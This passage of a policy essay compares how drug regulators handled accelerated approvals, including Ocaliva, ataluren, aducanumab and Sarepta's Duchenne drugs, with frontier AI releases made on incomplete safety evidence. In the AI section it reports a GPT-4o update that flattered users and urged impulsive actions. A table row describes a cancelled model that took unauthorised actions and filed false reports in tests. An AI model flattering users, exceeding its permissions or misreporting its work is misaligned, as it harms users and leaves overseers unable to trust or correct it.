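FDA's better argument was that switching makes the two groups' results more alike, so it can hide a benefit but cannot by itself make a helpful drug look harmful. Switching can also hide harm. The one early-stage patient in the placebo group who needed a transplant had stopped taking placebo, started the marketed drug the next day and taken it for about two years. Her transplant still counted as a placebo-group event under the trial's rules.

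The placebo group also remained valuable because obeticholic acid can injure the liver in a way that looks just like the disease getting worse, so a doctor treating one patient has little chance of telling the two apart. Doctors' reports exposed the danger in advanced cirrhosis, where the injuries were severe and sometimes sudden, but in early disease the signal came from comparing patients on the drug with patients on placebo.

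### The company's evidence from patient records

Intercept offered a second study, HEROES, based on American insurance claims linked to laboratory results, deaths and transplants. The company had considered two other databases, but an outside committee found one too small and the other full of data problems. In January 2022, FDA told Intercept that records could support its case but that the agency would judge the drug mainly on COBALT.

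HEROES compared 403 patients who had started obeticholic acid with 4,174 who had similarly abnormal blood tests but were not taking it. Researchers weighted the untreated patients to resemble the treated ones in age, blood results, cirrhosis and other recorded characteristics. In Intercept's main analysis, patients on the drug were 63% less likely at any given time to die, have a transplant or develop liver failure, a benefit COBALT had not found.

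The main analysis stopped counting treated patients' events 90 days after they stopped the drug. More than half of the treated patients stopped being counted early because their treatment changed, compared with about a fifth of the untreated patients. Treated patients had 1.66 events per 100 patient-years while they were counted and 4.42 afterwards. The drug may have protected patients until they stopped taking it, or patients may have stopped because they were getting sicker, in which case the analysis dropped the sickest patients just before their events occurred. FDA concluded that it could not tell from the data which explanation was correct.

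FDA then counted all deaths and transplants to the end of the study, whatever patients were taking. The hazard ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.38, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. Intercept's analyses that kept counting after patients stopped the drug also gave weaker results than its main one, with reductions of 36% and 41%. These results were still encouraging, but they depended on insurance codes for liver failure that nobody had checked against medical charts.

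FDA's advisers also noticed that the treated and untreated groups began to diverge within about six months, which is very fast for a drug meant to slow a disease that lasts decades. A difference that appears so early may well have existed before treatment began.

### Two endings

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | EMA's committee judges that COBALT has not shown a benefit | |
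| 27 June 2024 | Committee recommends revoking the authorisation | |
| 30 August 2024 | Commission revokes it | |
| 4 September 2024 | Court suspends the revocation | |
| 13 September 2024 | | FDA's advisers vote against the drug |
| November 2024 | Court lets the suspension end | FDA refuses full approval, but the drug stays on sale |
| September 2025 | | Intercept withdraws the drug at FDA's request |

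Advanz Pharma, which sold the drug in Europe, challenged the revocation in the EU's General Court, whose president suspended it five days after the Commission issued it. Van Bael & Bellis (2024), a law firm, explains that the suspension was a temporary measure, separate from the company's main action to have the decision annulled. While it lasted, Advanz Pharma (2024) described the drug as fully available to both new and existing patients. *The Pharma Letter's Ocaliva officially pulled off European market* (2024) reported in late November that the court had declined to extend the suspension, which put the revocation into force.

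In the United States, the advisers voted 13 to 1 that the evidence did not verify a benefit for the patients who could still take the drug. They voted 10 to 1, with three abstentions, that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. *FDA's Final Summary Minutes of the Gastrointestinal Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) record broad sympathy for patients with few options and for the difficulty of running COBALT once the drug was on sale. The member who voted yes both times thought the insurance records showed that the drug could help the right patient at the right dose.

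FDA refused full approval that November. The 2016 accelerated approval continued, and the agency said it was still considering the trial and other safety data, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Intercept loses Ocaliva FDA full approval bid in rare liver disease*. Epocrates notes that FDA also warned doctors in 2024 about serious liver injury in patients without cirrhosis. Ten months after the refusal, FDA asked Intercept to take the drug off the market and halted the company's trials of it. Intercept said it disagreed with FDA's view of the benefits and risks but respected the request, according to Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*.

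Europe was faster by about ten months counting from the end of the court's suspension, or a year from the Commission's decision. The main reason seems to be that the regulators were deciding different questions. European regulators were reviewing whether the drug should keep its authorisation, so a negative answer led to revocation. FDA was deciding on Intercept's application for full approval, which arrived nearly two years after COBALT had closed. Rejecting the application left the existing approval in place, and removing it required a separate step. FDA could have proposed withdrawal without waiting for the application.

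The annual renewal played little part in Europe's action. The Commission used a special review that it can request for any drug authorised through the EU's central procedure, including one with full approval. An annual renewal had already come due after COBALT closed, and the drug had stayed on sale. Neither regulator acted quickly. European patients could still get the drug 35 months after the trial ended, and American patients could still get it after 45 months. Some access continues, since EMA allowed the company to keep supplying existing patients through special programmes, and *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis* reports that the United Kingdom has kept its own approval.

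FDA still accepts the surrogate. In June and August 2024, it granted accelerated approval to two other drugs for the disease, elafibranor and seladelpar, based on the same combination of blood tests. COBALT shows that a good result on these tests can mask liver damage, but it does not prove that the tests are useless, because obeticholic acid may have helped bile flow while damaging livers. The makers of the newer drugs now have to confirm the drugs' benefit in patients who can choose between two marketed treatments, so they may lose even more of their placebo groups than Intercept did.

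### Ataluren's ten years of renewals

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that almost exclusively affects boys. Their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. In roughly one boy in ten, the cause is a misplaced stop signal in the gene, which makes cells end production of the protein too early. Ataluren is meant to help cells read past the signal.

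The European case for ataluren relied on how far patients could walk, whereas American approvals of other Duchenne drugs relied on a protein in muscle. In the first large trial, 174 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for 48 weeks, and researchers measured how far they could walk in six minutes. Those on the lower dose lost about 30 metres less than those on placebo, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance even in a revised analysis. Those on the higher dose did no better than placebo. EMA's committee turned the drug down in January 2014 but changed its mind after its maker, PTC Therapeutics, asked for a re-examination. The Commission granted a conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014, according to *EMA's Translarna*.

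PTC reported the results of its required confirmatory trial in October 2015. Among 228 boys, those on ataluren lost 13 metres less walking distance than those on placebo after 48 weeks, a difference that could easily have been chance. Among boys who could walk between 300 and 400 metres at the start, the difference was 43 metres. PTC had named that group in advance, so the finding deserved some attention. FDA was unconvinced and refused approval in 2017. The EU renewed the authorisation but required another trial, and in 2018 it extended the authorisation to children as young as two.

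The third trial lasted 18 months and enrolled about 360 boys. PTC reported in June 2022 that it had found no significant benefit in the group chosen for the main analysis, boys whose walking should have declined enough for a benefit to show. Across all participants, the treated boys lost about 14 metres less, which was statistically significant if one ignored the failure of the main analysis. The previous trial had found a benefit in a subgroup but not in the whole group. Together, the two results would fit a small real effect of about 13 or 14 metres, less than half of what the first trial had suggested, but they would also fit no effect in many of the boys.

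EMA's committee recommended against renewing ataluren's approval in September 2023. PTC asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its opinion in January 2024. The Commission normally follows the committee, but this time it sent the opinion back, and ataluren stayed on the market. It asked the committee to give more consideration to all the evidence, including patient registries, as *Action Duchenne's PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation* reports.

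The registry data were PTC's strongest argument. Boys on ataluren in an international registry had kept walking about five years longer than matched boys in an older study of the disease, and parents understandably gave great weight to so large a benefit. But the two groups had received care in different places and partly at different times, and matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. As with Ocaliva, the non-randomized evidence looked far better than the trial results, and a drug that delayed the loss of walking by five years should have produced a clearer result over 18 months.

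In June 2024, after EMA consulted more experts and reviewed additional data, the committee again recommended against renewal. PTC again asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its view in October. MedicalBrief reports that the committee acknowledged the great need for a treatment but considered the data comprehensive and the benefit unconfirmed, even in the boys expected to respond best. The finding that the data were comprehensive mattered legally because it meant the EU had no more data to wait for.

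The Commission accepted the recommendation on 28 March 2025, ten years and eight months after it first authorised the drug. Muscular Dystrophy UK and *Duchenne UK's European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)* both list a negative opinion that March in addition to the four above. Even then, the company told families in *PTC Therapeutics' Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) that individual EU countries might still allow access, which it took as a sign of the drug's safety and benefit. That is a generous reading, since such arrangements exist for patients without alternatives and do not certify that a treatment works. Ataluren also remained available in Britain's National Health Service.

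The one-year limit failed to stop ataluren for two reasons. First, the authorisation stayed valid until the Commission decided on renewal, so each re-examination added months to the drug's time on sale. The final decision came 18 months after the first negative opinion on renewal, longer than the authorisation itself was supposed to last. Second, and causing a larger delay, the EU treated the drug's efficacy as unresolved after the failed trial of 2015. It ordered another study and extended the authorisation while waiting nearly seven years for the results.

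The EU's 2017 decision to set that new condition is defensible. The subgroup result was plausible, the disease is terrible, and ataluren's side effects were fairly mild. The renewal also required the committee to review the drug every year, which nobody at FDA had to do with midodrine. But a regulator that keeps renewing an approval while it waits for evidence needs to decide in advance which result would end the wait, and the EU does not appear to have done so for ataluren.

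### Olaratumab, gone within months

Both systems can move quickly, as they did with olaratumab (Lartruvo). Patients with soft-tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers, took it with doxorubicin, an old chemotherapy drug. In a randomised trial of 133 patients, median survival was 26.5 months with olaratumab and 14.7 months with doxorubicin alone. Tumours started growing again only about two and a half months later in patients who took olaratumab than in those who did not, so the survival gain was surprisingly large. The FDA granted accelerated approval in October 2016, and the EU granted conditional authorisation in November.

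The maker, Eli Lilly, had almost finished recruiting for its confirmatory trial by then. In January 2019, it announced that survival among the trial's 509 patients was about 20 months both with and without the drug. Within days, EMA advised doctors not to start new patients on it. Lilly said in April that it would withdraw olaratumab worldwide, and the Commission revoked the authorisation in July.

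Europe revoked approval of Lilly's sarcoma drug in six months, compared with about 33 months for ataluren after its last trial. Regulators had the same powers in both cases. Lilly's trial gave a clear survival result, with too little switching to the marketed drug to distort the comparison. Lilly also had many other products to sell, whereas Ocaliva was Intercept's only marketed drug and Translarna was one of PTC's main sources of income. Sarcoma patients lost less from withdrawal, since they could continue with doxorubicin, while most boys taking ataluren had no similar treatment.

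## Aducanumab and the Duchenne drugs, approved over reviewers' objections

Eli Lilly gave up olaratumab within months because one trial had clearly found no survival benefit. FDA had no such clear result for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab or for Sarepta Therapeutics' drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In several of these cases, senior officials approved the drug even though FDA's reviewers or outside advisers thought the evidence was too weak.

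### Two identical trials with different results

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, and companies have spent decades trying to remove it. Aducanumab, sold by Biogen as Aduhelm, is an antibody that attaches to the deposits so that the immune system clears them.

Biogen tested aducanumab in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every month for 18 months. Doctors then scored their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials because neither was likely to succeed, according to an interim analysis.

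Seven months later, Biogen said that one of them had succeeded after all. It had analysed a larger dataset, which included patients who completed treatment between the cut-off for the interim analysis and the halt. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a slowing of 22%, but in ENGAGE they declined slightly more.

Biogen attributed the trials' conflicting results to a dosing change. Partway through, it had raised the dose for patients with a gene variant that makes side effects more likely, and more patients in EMERGE had received the full dose for long enough. This could be true, but Biogen found the explanation after seeing the results, and it is just as possible that EMERGE was the misleading trial. A third trial could have settled the question.

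In November 2020, FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The committee did not consider accelerated approval, because FDA officials had said they were not treating amyloid as a surrogate.

On 7 June 2021, FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval, with amyloid as the surrogate. *OIG Report Seeks Better Oversight, Records for FDA's Accelerated Approvals* (Caffrey, 2025) summarises the inspector general's account, in which FDA turned to the surrogate when ordinary approval seemed out of reach. Members of the advisory committee resigned, and one said he did not want to be part of a "sham process".

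FDA argued that in earlier trials of such antibodies, larger reductions in amyloid were associated with slower decline. Biogen's own data weakened this argument, because aducanumab also cleared amyloid in ENGAGE, though somewhat less than in EMERGE, and those patients did not decline more slowly than patients on placebo. The risks were better established than the benefit. About 35% of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, compared with about 3% on placebo, although most had no symptoms.

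FDA gave Biogen until February 2030, nearly nine years after approval, to submit the results of a confirmatory trial that had not started. By then, most people who had early Alzheimer's in 2021 would have reached the late stages of the disease or died.

### Medicare as a second gate

Most Americans with Alzheimer's are over 65 and have Medicare, which normally pays for FDA-approved drugs given by infusion. Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. At that price, treating half a million people would have cost $28 billion a year, mostly from public funds.

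Medicare's legal test differs from FDA's. It pays for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and its officials can decide for the whole country what meets that test. In April 2022, they set a rule for all antibodies that target amyloid. Medicare would pay for drugs with accelerated approval only for patients in a randomised trial under FDA or the National Institutes of Health. It would pay more widely for drugs with full approval based on a benefit to patients, as long as doctors submitted data on how their patients fared.

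Medicare's rule gave Biogen an incentive to prove the drug's benefit that FDA's 2030 deadline had not, because the company could earn little until it had proof. Drug makers and patient groups objected that Medicare was overruling the agency with the expertise to judge drugs. They also pointed out that patients far from a research hospital would have no access, and that patients who joined a trial might get a placebo. The first objection seems weak, because FDA had decided only that a benefit was reasonably likely, and Medicare could refuse to pay without contradicting that.

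Biogen halved the price, but sales came to only a few million dollars a year. In January 2024, it announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which had begun enrolling in 2022. It said the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or efficacy and that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. IntuitionLabs dates the formal withdrawal to 1 November 2024.

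Medicare's rule spared many patients a drug of doubtful value and saved a great deal of money, but it did not produce the missing evidence. Once Biogen had lost most of its potential sales, it no longer had a reason to finish the trial, so nobody knows whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease.

### Lecanemab, confirmed in six months

FDA used the same surrogate for lecanemab (Leqembi), an amyloid antibody that the Japanese company Eisai sells with Biogen's help. It granted accelerated approval on 6 January 2023, based on amyloid scans from a trial of 856 people. By then, Eisai had finished a much larger trial, in which 1,795 people received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo on the same 18-point scale, a slowing of 27%. FDA converted the approval to a traditional one that July, and Medicare began paying for the drug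 for patients outside trials.

Doctors still disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and about 13% of patients on lecanemab had brain swelling. But the trial was large and its result was clear, which was not true of either of Biogen's aducanumab trials.

Lecanemab's success makes amyloid a more credible surrogate, but it does not show that aducanumab works. The two antibodies bind to different forms of amyloid, and a drug may need to clear most of the deposits before patients benefit. Accelerated approval put lecanemab on sale six months before its full approval, but most patients gained almost nothing because Medicare's rule kept them from getting the drug until then.

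### Three parts per thousand

Dystrophin, the protein that boys with Duchenne lack, cushions muscle cells when they contract. Cells assemble the instructions for making it from many pieces of the gene, and in some boys a missing piece makes the rest unreadable. Sarepta's eteplirsen (Exondys 51) makes cells skip one more piece, so the remaining pieces fit together and produce a shorter protein. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have similar shortened proteins. About 13% of boys with Duchenne have mutations that the drug targets.

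Sarepta's main trial of eteplirsen had 12 boys, four of them on placebo for the first 24 weeks. In 2013, its researchers reported large increases in the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin. FDA asked three pathologists to re-read the images without knowing which boys had taken the drug, and most of the increase disappeared. The four boys who had switched from placebo to the drug showed no increase.

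After 180 weeks of treatment, the boys' muscles contained an average of 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin. Sarepta had usable muscle from before treatment for only three of the 11 boys it tested, so it compared the others with untreated boys from outside the trial. This seriously weakened the evidence, because with quantities this small, a slightly different starting level could account for much of the apparent gain.

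In June 2016, FDA asked for samples from another study that was still running. Janet Woodcock, who headed FDA's drug centre, wrote to Sarepta that the agency expected to approve the drug within four business days if the samples showed "a meaningful increase" in dystrophin. She did not say how large an increase would be meaningful. Among the 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the company treated values too low to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1% of the normal level.

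The increase was statistically significant, so eteplirsen did produce some dystrophin. The dispute was over whether so little of it could help. Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the drug, set out the reviewers' case in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). He compared the gain to clearing a thirty-second of an inch of snow from a pavement under ten inches. Specialists had suggested that patients would need about 10% of normal dystrophin to benefit measurably.

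The clinical evidence was thin. Eteplirsen had not improved walking distance at 24 weeks, when there was still a placebo group, and after more than three years the boys' decline looked much like that of untreated boys. Woodcock found that boys with more dystrophin had declined more slowly on a scale of movement skills. Unger repeated the analysis with all of each boy's scores and concluded that there was no correlation, though his own figure (an R² of 0.36) indicates a moderate one. That correlation came from about ten boys, however, and was mostly due to one or two of them.

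### The case for approval, and the reviewers' answer

Families had followed the drug closely since the 2013 paper. More than 50 people registered to speak when FDA's advisers met in April 2016, and Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval. Doctors who specialised in the disease also wrote to FDA to protest the delay (UCLA, 2016). For a parent whose son would soon lose the ability to walk, a drug with few known side effects was worth trying even if it was unlikely to work.

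Woodcock's more general argument is recorded in FDA's *Summary Review* (2016), in a memo by the internal board that examined the dispute. She told the advisers that regulators work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails but seldom consider the opposite mistake of refusing one that works, whose consequences fall mostly on patients. She also said that accelerated approval would be pointless if it required as much certainty as ordinary approval, and that FDA would sometimes get it wrong.

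She rejected the 10% threshold because no drug had raised dystrophin before, so nobody could know how much was enough. She thought a boy could benefit without moving into the milder Becker category, since another six months or a year of walking would matter a great deal. She also thought that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without approval it would run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs.

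The advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six in favour were the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. Unger then appealed against Woodcock's decision to FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, and made several arguments that went beyond this one drug:

- Boys would need weekly infusions, often through a permanent catheter, and some would get serious infections.
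- Some families might cut back on steroids, which do slow the disease.
- Companies testing better drugs would struggle to recruit boys who were already taking eteplirsen.
- If an increase of 0.3% was enough, it was hard to see what statistically significant increase would be too small.

He also recalled a heart operation of the 1990s in which surgeons used a laser to make channels in the heart muscle of patients with no other options. Patients reported great relief in small studies without a proper comparison group. Later trials that compared the operation with sham surgery found no benefit. In one review, 6.8% of patients who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with 0.8% of those who did not.

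Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, led the board and agreed with Unger on the science. She added that the dose was probably too low. Much higher doses had produced a much larger effect in animals, and the reviewers had wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 mg per kilogram. FDA was about to approve 30 mg. I think this was the reviewers' best point, because it offered families something better than a refusal.

 

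The board found that Woodcock had heard Unger's views, but criticised her for telling the reviewers in early May, before she had seen their draft reviews, that she meant to approve the drug. It urged Califf to have the science examined independently. He deferred to Woodcock instead, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016. In a memo quoted in a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, he found no sign of undue outside influence on her and wrote that the "serious shortcomings" of Sarepta's research should not set a broad precedent.

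### The sister drugs and ESSENCE

Sarepta had two more drugs that worked the same way on other pieces of the gene. Golodirsen (Vyondys 53) raised dystrophin from 0.10% to 1.02% of normal in a study of 25 boys. FDA refused it in August 2019, citing kidney damage in animals and infections from infusion ports, but reversed the decision four months later after Sarepta appealed. In February 2021, it approved casimersen (Amondys 45), which had raised dystrophin from 0.93% to 1.74%, compared with a rise of about 0.2 points in a placebo group.

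The confirmatory trial for both drugs, ESSENCE, had started in 2016 and enrolled about 225 boys. Two-thirds received weekly infusions of whichever drug suited their mutation, and the rest received a placebo. After 96 weeks, researchers compared how fast the two groups could climb four steps. All the boys then took the drug for another 48 weeks. When FDA approved golodirsen, it expected the trial to finish by 2024.

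Sarepta announced in November 2025 that ESSENCE had missed its primary endpoint. The boys on the drugs did slightly better on average, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The company blamed pandemic disruption to the trial and the uneven pace of the disease, and its post hoc analyses looked more favourable. Those two problems could have hidden a small benefit. Even so, treatment had raised dystrophin without making the boys climb stairs measurably faster, the outcome Unger had predicted for eteplirsen.

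Unger wrote that excitement over the 2013 results had led Sarepta to declare a placebo-controlled trial of eteplirsen no longer feasible. Yet for ESSENCE, the company recruited boys with the same disease who might receive placebo infusions for nearly two years, which suggests that such a trial would have been possible before approval.

Sarepta is now seeking full approval for both drugs, and FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027. The company says its applications combine ESSENCE with studies of patients in ordinary care, one of which links golodirsen to a 7.5-year delay in needing a ventilator at night. Breathing fails later than walking, so a benefit to breathing might not appear in a two-year trial of younger boys. But the studies of ordinary care were not randomised, and they have the same weakness as ataluren's registry.

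Eteplirsen still has only accelerated approval after ten years. FDA had required a two-year randomised trial comparing the approved dose with a higher one, and the inspector general noted in January 2025 that it was running late. More than 1,800 people have taken Sarepta's three drugs. Sarepta (2026) reports sales of about $240 million for them in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $231 million in the second, so the failed trial has not visibly deterred doctors. Unlike most Alzheimer's patients, boys with Duchenne often have Medicaid, which must cover nearly all FDA-approved drugs, so insurance coverage was not a second barrier.

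### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy given as a single infusion. It uses a harmless virus to deliver a gene for a much-shortened dystrophin, which the boy's muscles then make. In its first randomised trial, of 41 boys, those who received the drug produced the protein but did not score significantly better than those on placebo on a scale of movement skills. FDA's reviewers opposed approval, but Peter Marks, the head of its biological products centre, overruled them. In June 2023 FDA granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk.

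The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already fully enrolled, and it reported results that October. It followed 125 boys aged four to seven for a year. Treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. Treated boys did better on some timed tests, such as rising from the floor.

Researchers normally treat such secondary results only as hints once the main endpoint has failed, but Marks considered them convincing together with the protein data. In June 2024, he again overruled his staff, and FDA gave Elevidys full approval for everyone aged four and over who could walk. It also gave accelerated approval for those who could not walk, who had no other prospect of treatment but for whom there was the least data.

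In March 2025, Sarepta reported that a teenage boy had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it reported a second death. Neither boy could walk. In July, FDA learned that a man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for a different muscular dystrophy, had also died of acute liver failure. The agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, then paused them, and about a week later resumed supplying boys who could walk.

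FDA added its most serious warning to Elevidys in November 2025 and limited the drug to patients who can walk. According to IntuitionLabs, the approval for patients who cannot walk was formally withdrawn on 12 January 2026, about 19 months after FDA granted it. The label now also advises against treating people with existing liver damage (Sarepta, 2026).

Doctors had seen liver injury in the trials, but no deaths. The trials included only a handful of boys who cannot walk, so they were unlikely to reveal the danger to this group. By the summer of 2025, roughly 140 such patients had received Elevidys, so two deaths amount to about one in 70. At that rate, a trial group of eight would have had about a one-in-nine chance of including a death. These patients are also usually older and heavier, and the dose rises with weight, so they receive more of the virus.

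Doctors recognised within about a year that Elevidys could cause fatal liver failure, because acute liver failure is dramatic and rare in teenagers with Duchenne. Liver injury from obeticholic acid had been harder to recognise because it looked like the disease being treated. A modest benefit is even harder to see in ordinary use, and ten years of prescribing have not established whether eteplirsen helps.

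The remedy was also limited. Narrowing the label protected only those who had not yet received the gene therapy, because nobody can remove it after the infusion. Sarepta is now testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system makes the treatment safer for boys who cannot walk, and expects the first results from the full group in early 2027 (Sarepta, 2026).

### How one approval lowers the bar for the next

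Califf did not want eteplirsen to become a precedent, but Unger doubted that a memo could prevent that. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* quotes an email in which Unger warned that FDA could now approve drugs for rare diseases on a centre director's judgement alone.

| Drug | Early evidence | Randomised evidence on movement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
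| Eteplirsen | Dystrophin up by about 0.3 points | No benefit at 24 weeks in 12 boys; larger trial late | Accelerated approval |
| Golodirsen | Dystrophin up by about 0.9 points | ESSENCE missed its endpoint | Accelerated approval, conversion under review |
| Casimersen | Dystrophin up by about 0.8 points | ESSENCE missed its endpoint | Accelerated approval, conversion under review |
| Elevidys | Shortened dystrophin in muscle | EMBARK missed its endpoint | Full approval for patients who can walk |

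The record on Duchenne drugs supports Unger. An agency has to treat similar applications alike or explain why it does not. Once FDA had accepted a gain of 0.3 points, it could not easily object to a gain of 0.9, and it initially refused golodirsen on safety grounds instead. A centre director overruled his reviewers twice on Elevidys, the second time after the confirmatory trial had missed its endpoint. Each approval also gave Sarepta more revenue and more families a treatment they did not want to lose.

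The best argument for approval is that it could fund further research. Woodcock expected it to, and it probably did help Sarepta complete ESSENCE and develop Elevidys. But so far the research has mostly failed to confirm the benefit of the drugs that funded it.

It is harder to show that the lower standard spread to other diseases. FDA refused ataluren in 2017, a year after approving eteplirsen. With both eteplirsen and aducanumab, officials turned to a surrogate endpoint when the clinical results disappointed, but the law already allowed this, and the disputes over the two drugs were different. The reaction to aducanumab also pushed toward stricter oversight, leading to the inspector general's reviews and helping persuade Congress to pass FDORA.

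FDA's decision on golodirsen and casimersen will show how far the standard has moved. If FDA grants full approval, Sarepta will have converted two more drugs after a confirmatory trial that missed its main endpoint. If FDA refuses, the accelerated approvals will continue, as Ocaliva's did, until FDA or Sarepta ends them.

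## Frontier AI models released on incomplete safety evidence, 2025 and 2026

When the FDA approved eteplirsen, it published the objections of the reviewers Woodcock had overruled. The developer of an AI model usually designs the safety tests, judges the results, decides whether to release the model and chooses how much of this to make public, so outsiders often know what happened only from the developer's own account.

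OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases models in steps, watches how people use them and applies the lessons to later versions. The company explained this approach in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". It also conceded that "sometimes our evals [evaluations] will lag behind what we learn in practice".

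OpenAI made this claim about subtle or emerging problems, such as a change in a model's tone. It said it tested extensively before launch for the severe risks it already knew about. So the doctrine, as OpenAI stated it there, does not call for releasing a model to find out whether it helps people build weapons. It does depend on the developer noticing a problem quickly and acting on it.

| Model | Release | Problem | Response |
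|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | No published safety report | Six-page report after three weeks |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | Excessive flattery | Reversal began on 28 April |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | A reported way around its safeguards | Government order on 12 June, return on 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Strong hacking ability, known beforehand | Restrictions from the first day |
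| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | None | Unauthorised actions and false reports in tests | Cancelled in late September 2026 |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and advertised it as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model and what risks it found. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".

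According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised to publish safety reports three times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including results on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to break the safeguards. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models.

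On 2 April 2025, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. Two weeks later, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the model was generally available and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

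Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six pages "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes two explanations he thought possible. Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have decided to hold back results until the model left preview. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it lacked the evidence or was withholding it. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

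Google could defend itself partly because none of its promises set a deadline. An EU specific obligation has a due date, so regulators can at least measure how late a company is. Google could also say that a preview was not yet a full release, although people were already using the model through two Google products and the company was offering it widely to American college students.

The fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came in June 2025, when the model left preview. It reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the level at which Google's policy requires stronger protection. Readers would expect a safety report at launch to include this finding. That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, of a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025).

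Nobody has shown that the delay caused harm, and Google seems to have become more punctual. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so that card was not late.

### Keeping score on voluntary promises

Like Google, OpenAI released products in early 2025 without a safety report. It published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after release and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. A company whose safety promise covers only frontier models also decides which models count as frontier.

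Companies can also change their safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does about them. It dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before release. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some specialists praised OpenAI for being open about the changes, and others were alarmed by them.

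In August 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two co-authors graded 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the promise to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers graded only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights well. But outsiders get little assurance from a promise they cannot check.

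The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more generally. In July 2025, its panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. These grades depend on the panel's judgement of good practice, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so they are less useful than Wang and her co-authors' scores for finding out whether companies did what they said they would.

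Neither exercise resembles FDA's public database of confirmatory studies, which Dardouri and DiStefano used to count 24 overdue studies. No government keeps a list of voluntary AI commitments with due dates, so researchers have to piece together the record from company publications.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI had already made several major updates to the model's personality. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

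Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI. In the last stage of training, the company scores a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

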